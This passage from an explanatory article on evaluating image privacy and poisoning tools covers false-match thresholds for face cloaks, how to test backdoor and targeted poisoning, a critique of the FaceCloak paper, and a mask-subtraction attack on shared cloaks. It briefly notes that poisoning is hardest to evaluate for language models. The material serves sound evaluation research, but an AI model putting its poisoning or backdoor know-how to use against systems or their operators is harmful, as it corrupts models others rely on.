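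Operators can set that threshold by choosing a false-match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. For a rate of one in 1,000, they compare many pairs of photos of different people and choose the threshold that only one pair in 1,000 exceeds. The tester then counts how many cloaked photos score below the threshold when compared with uncloaked photos of the same person.

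An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the similarity scores between photos of different people follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Scores between cloaked and real photos of the same person average 0.25, with the same spread.

| False-match rate | Threshold | Cloaked photos that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 72% |
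| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 99% |

The cloak is the same in all three rows, so a paper that reports 99 per cent protection without the false-match rate omits the more important number. Strict thresholds make cloaks look more effective, but operators of large automatic systems need them, because a search among a million strangers at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would return about 1,000 false matches. An investigator reviewing a list of candidates can use a looser threshold or none, and a cloak that has passed only a strict-threshold test might fail under those conditions.

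The tester has to set the threshold using unaltered photos before looking at the cloaked ones. The report should also include how often the system misses unaltered photos. If it already misses 40 per cent of them, a protection rate of 50 per cent means that cloaking added only 10 percentage points.

### Retraining for every poisoning test

In a poisoning test, researchers alter part of the training data, train a model on the full set from random weights, and count its errors on unseen clean images. They need a second model, trained the same way on clean data, to tell how many of those errors come from the poison. If they altered a large share of the data, they can train a third model on only the remaining clean images to check whether the first model still learned anything from the altered ones.

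Researchers evaluate availability poisoning by measuring the model's overall accuracy on clean images, and a targeted attack by checking whether the model misclassifies the chosen input. For a backdoor, they measure both how often the trigger produces the attacker's label and how accurate the model is without the trigger. Accuracy matters because a backdoor that works reliably is still useless if it damages the model so badly that the operator discards it.

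Chance affects the results of poisoning tests more than those of evasion tests. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. An evasion test can get a thousand results from one model by altering a thousand test images, but a targeted poisoning run gives only one result, which is whether the model misreads the chosen photo. If an attack works in 7 out of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent. With 70 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 per cent.

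Testing other settings multiplies the number of training runs. Every combination of three shares of poisoned data, four network designs, three kinds of augmentation and five random seeds would require 180 runs, so researchers are tempted to test only a few.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) examined how poisoning attacks perform when the test settings change. They note that practitioners in one industry survey had ranked poisoning as their greatest concern among attacks on machine learning. Yet researchers had not tested poisoning methods in consistent or realistic settings, even when the methods had the same aims. They found that the results depended heavily on the test setup and that existing attacks may not work in realistic conditions.

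A poison has to work through the whole training process, so any change to that process can interfere with it, whereas an evasion attack depends only on the finished weights. For example, blending pairs of training images or starting from pretrained weights undid much of the protection from Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise.

Schwarzschild and colleagues responded by building standardised benchmarks to compare attacks under the same conditions. But designers can tune a new method to a benchmark's settings, so they still need to vary those settings themselves. Evaluation is even harder for language models. Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties across six areas of research, and poisoning is the only area that has all seven, partly because datasets are messy and training is expensive. Researchers who can barely afford to train a large model once can't measure how much the results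 vary from run to run.

### One photo in thirty

A success rate that is high enough for an attacker can be too low for a protector, because an attacker who fails can often try again, but a protector can't take back a photo that an operator has copied.

Suppose a recogniser matches each of a person's 30 posted photos with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that it matches none of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so it has about a 96 per cent chance of matching at least one. A tool that protects 90 per cent of photos will therefore probably fail this person. For a 95 per cent chance that the recogniser matches none of the 30, its probability of matching each photo must be no more than 0.17 per cent. By the same calculation, an attacker whose method works one time in ten has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts.

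Results for real photos of the same person aren't independent. A cloak may work better on some faces than others, in which case it tends to succeed or fail on all of a person's photos together. In the extreme case, the recogniser would match every photo of one person in ten and none of anyone else, so a randomly chosen person would have a 10 per cent risk of being matched. An average over photos can't distinguish this from the independent case, so researchers should also report the share of people whose photos all went unmatched. They usually have the data, because most face datasets contain several photos of each person.

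Some people who use these methods for protection can accept more failures than others. Someone in patterned glasses may need to get past only one camera once, and an artist may be satisfied if imitations are too incoherent to sell. The standard is stricter for reference photos, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one uncloaked picture was enough to defeat both of the cloaks they tested.

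### Reading a comparison of face cloaks

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which computes one mask per person and adds it to all of that person's photos. The user supplies a single picture, from which an image generator makes eight synthetic portraits. The program then searches for a mask that moves the portraits' embeddings away from the most similar face in a collection and towards the least similar one.

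The table shows protection success on Privacy-Commons, one of the paper's two main datasets, for masks computed on the network ArcFace. In the first three columns of figures, protection succeeds if the closest stored photo shows somebody else. In the last column, it succeeds only if none of the five closest photos shows the right person. OPOM and AdvCloak are earlier tools that also make one mask per person, and the table includes the version of each with the best average.

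| Target network | OPOM | AdvCloak | FaceCloak | FaceCloak, five closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 78.0% | 81.1% | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| CosFace | 70.2% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| SFace | 76.1% | 79.0% | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| MobileNet | 79.2% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 76.0% |
| SENet | 82.9% | 80.2% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| IR50 | 58.7% | 79.0% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| Average | 74.2% | 79.8% | 85.4% | 79.3% |

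Yahn and colleagues ran only their own tool, FaceCloak, and copied the figures for the others from earlier papers. Differences between the tools' figures may therefore come partly from different network versions or ways of preparing the photos. One network, IR50, accounts for more than half of FaceCloak's average lead over AdvCloak. On the other five, the lead averages about 3 percentage points.

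The lowest protection rate also matters more to a protector than the average, because the operator chooses the network. Against CosFace, FaceCloak protects 77.2 per cent of photos, or 70.1 per cent if an investigator looks at five candidates. Even at the tool's highest rate in these tests, 97.9 per cent against IR50 with masks computed on another network, there would be about a 47 per cent chance of at least one match among 30 independent photos.

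Budgets also need to be compared carefully. Yahn and colleagues chose a budget of 8/255 to match the earlier tools, but they allow 32/255 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail. Without these larger budgets or a further step that learns which pixels matter most, FaceCloak averaged 76.6 per cent on Privacy-Commons over the three networks they used to compute masks, compared with about 79.4 per cent for AdvCloak. The larger budget around the facial features raised FaceCloak's average to 85.8 per cent, so most of its advantage on this dataset depends on changing those areas more.

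Two of the paper's tables disagree about FaceCloak's result on the second dataset, which is of celebrities. The main comparison gives an average of about 81 per cent. In the test of FaceCloak's components, that is the figure for the version without the larger budgets, and the full version reaches 87.5 per cent. Both figures are well above the copied results for AdvCloak.

Yahn and colleagues tested ten networks, all of them research models, and no commercial service. In a separate test, networks judge whether two photos show the same person. This requires a threshold, but the paper doesn't give one or the corresponding false-match rate. The researchers also applied noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness and contrast to the cloaked photos, and report that the protection held up well.

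FaceCloak puts the same mask on every photo of a person, so an operator who knows about the tool and finds both the original and cloaked versions of one photo could subtract one from the other to get an approximate copy of the mask. They could then remove it from the person's other photos. An adaptive evaluation of FaceCloak should include this attack. Fawkes makes a different cloak for each photo, partly to avoid a shared pattern.

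### Transfer, adaptation and readiness

Zhang and colleagues propose three axes for comparing different kinds of protective tools. Transferability describes how much the protector knew about the tested system, from knowing its exact weights to having only a surrogate model. Adaptability describes what the opponent did to the protected picture. In a static test the opponent does nothing, in a routine test they compress or resize the picture as any website might, and in an adaptive test they try to defeat the protection. Deployment readiness ranges from laboratory experiments, through tests with commercial services or human users, to sustained use.

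Researchers have validated most protections against static or weakly adaptive opponents, and there is little evidence from outside the laboratory. This is a serious gap because the operator acts last and can try as often as it likes.

The detailed gradings are more mixed. Of 34 tools against editing and other uses of finished image generators, Zhang and colleagues grade 18 as adaptive. A tool gets this grade if somebody tried an informed countermeasure against it, whether or not the protection survived. Targeted Ensemble Defense has the grade even though purification weakened it. Of 48 tools against unauthorised training, they class 25 as non-adaptive and only three as resistant to purification.

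The gradings of face privacy tools are harder to use. The survey records whether a tool adjusts to the content of a photo or lets an authorised person undo the change, instead of using the three levels of adaptability. It also records where the protection takes place, for instance on the user's device before uploading, instead of grading readiness. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether an informed operator has tested the tool, and face cloaks can't be compared with the other families on the same scale.

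Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce in every family. Thirteen of the 34 tools against generators have some, but for ten of them it comes only from studies with people. DORMANT and IDProtector were tested against commercial services, and the evaluation of AIR used a commercial recogniser to score the results. None of the 34 has a record of sustained use.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest measuring the extra resources, such as data, computing time or queries, that an operator needs to train a usable model despite a protection. This measure would suit protectors who only hope to delay an operator or make its work more expensive. It would also identify tools that block one standard training run but fail after a few minutes of extra work.

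### Testing whether people can see the change

Many evaluations don't test whether people can see the changes. Meymani and Razavi-Far define "imperceptible" by the perturbation budget alone, and some of their budgets reach 0.09, or about 23 brightness steps. Yahn and colleagues use five metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS, and sample pictures, but no panel of viewers.

The smaller the effect a test with viewers should detect, the more judgements it needs. If viewers choose between an original and an altered photo, and can really pick the altered one 60 per cent of the time, about 150 independent judgements give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If they can pick it only 52 per cent of the time, the test needs about 3,900. Ten judgements from one person aren't fully independent, because some people have sharper eyes or better screens, so many ratings from a few viewers are weaker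 evidence than they seem.

The right question to ask viewers also depends on the purpose of the change. People who post portraits care whether they would be willing to share the result, the question used in AuraMask, while a poisoner cares whether someone checking the dataset would remove the picture. The table lists what a sound test of each family should report.

| Family | Main result | What to vary | Informed opponent | Question for people |
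|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a classifier, or a defence against one | Attack success or robust accuracy at several budgets | Distance measure, access, type of attack | Attacker who designs an attack for the finished defence | Can viewers detect the change, and is the right label still clear? |
| Disguise or patterned clothing | Share of people and of whole recordings that escape, compared with ordinary clothes or make-up | Distance, angle, light, model | Operator who retrains on pictures of the design | Does it look suspicious where the wearer would use it? |
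| Photo cloak | Share of photos and of people protected, at a stated false-match rate and among the closest candidates | Network, whether probes or reference photos carry the cloak, number of unaltered photos | Operator who uses a newer network, trains on cloaked photos or removes the cloak | Can viewers detect it without the original, and would the owner post it? |
| Unlearnable data | Accuracy on clean images, compared with training on clean data and on the unprotected part alone | Share protected, network, pretraining, augmentation, random seed | Operator who uses adversarial training or purification | Can viewers detect the noise in a single photo? |
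| Targeted or backdoor poisoning | Success on the target or trigger, and accuracy on everything else | Number of poisoned examples, network, augmentation, random seed | Operator who screens the data or retrains the model | Would somebody checking images and labels remove the poisoned ones? |
| Protection against image generators | How often people still recognise the person or style in usable results | Generator, editing or fine-tuning method, text prompts, share protected | Operator who purifies the pictures first | Can viewers detect the change, and would the owner post the picture? |
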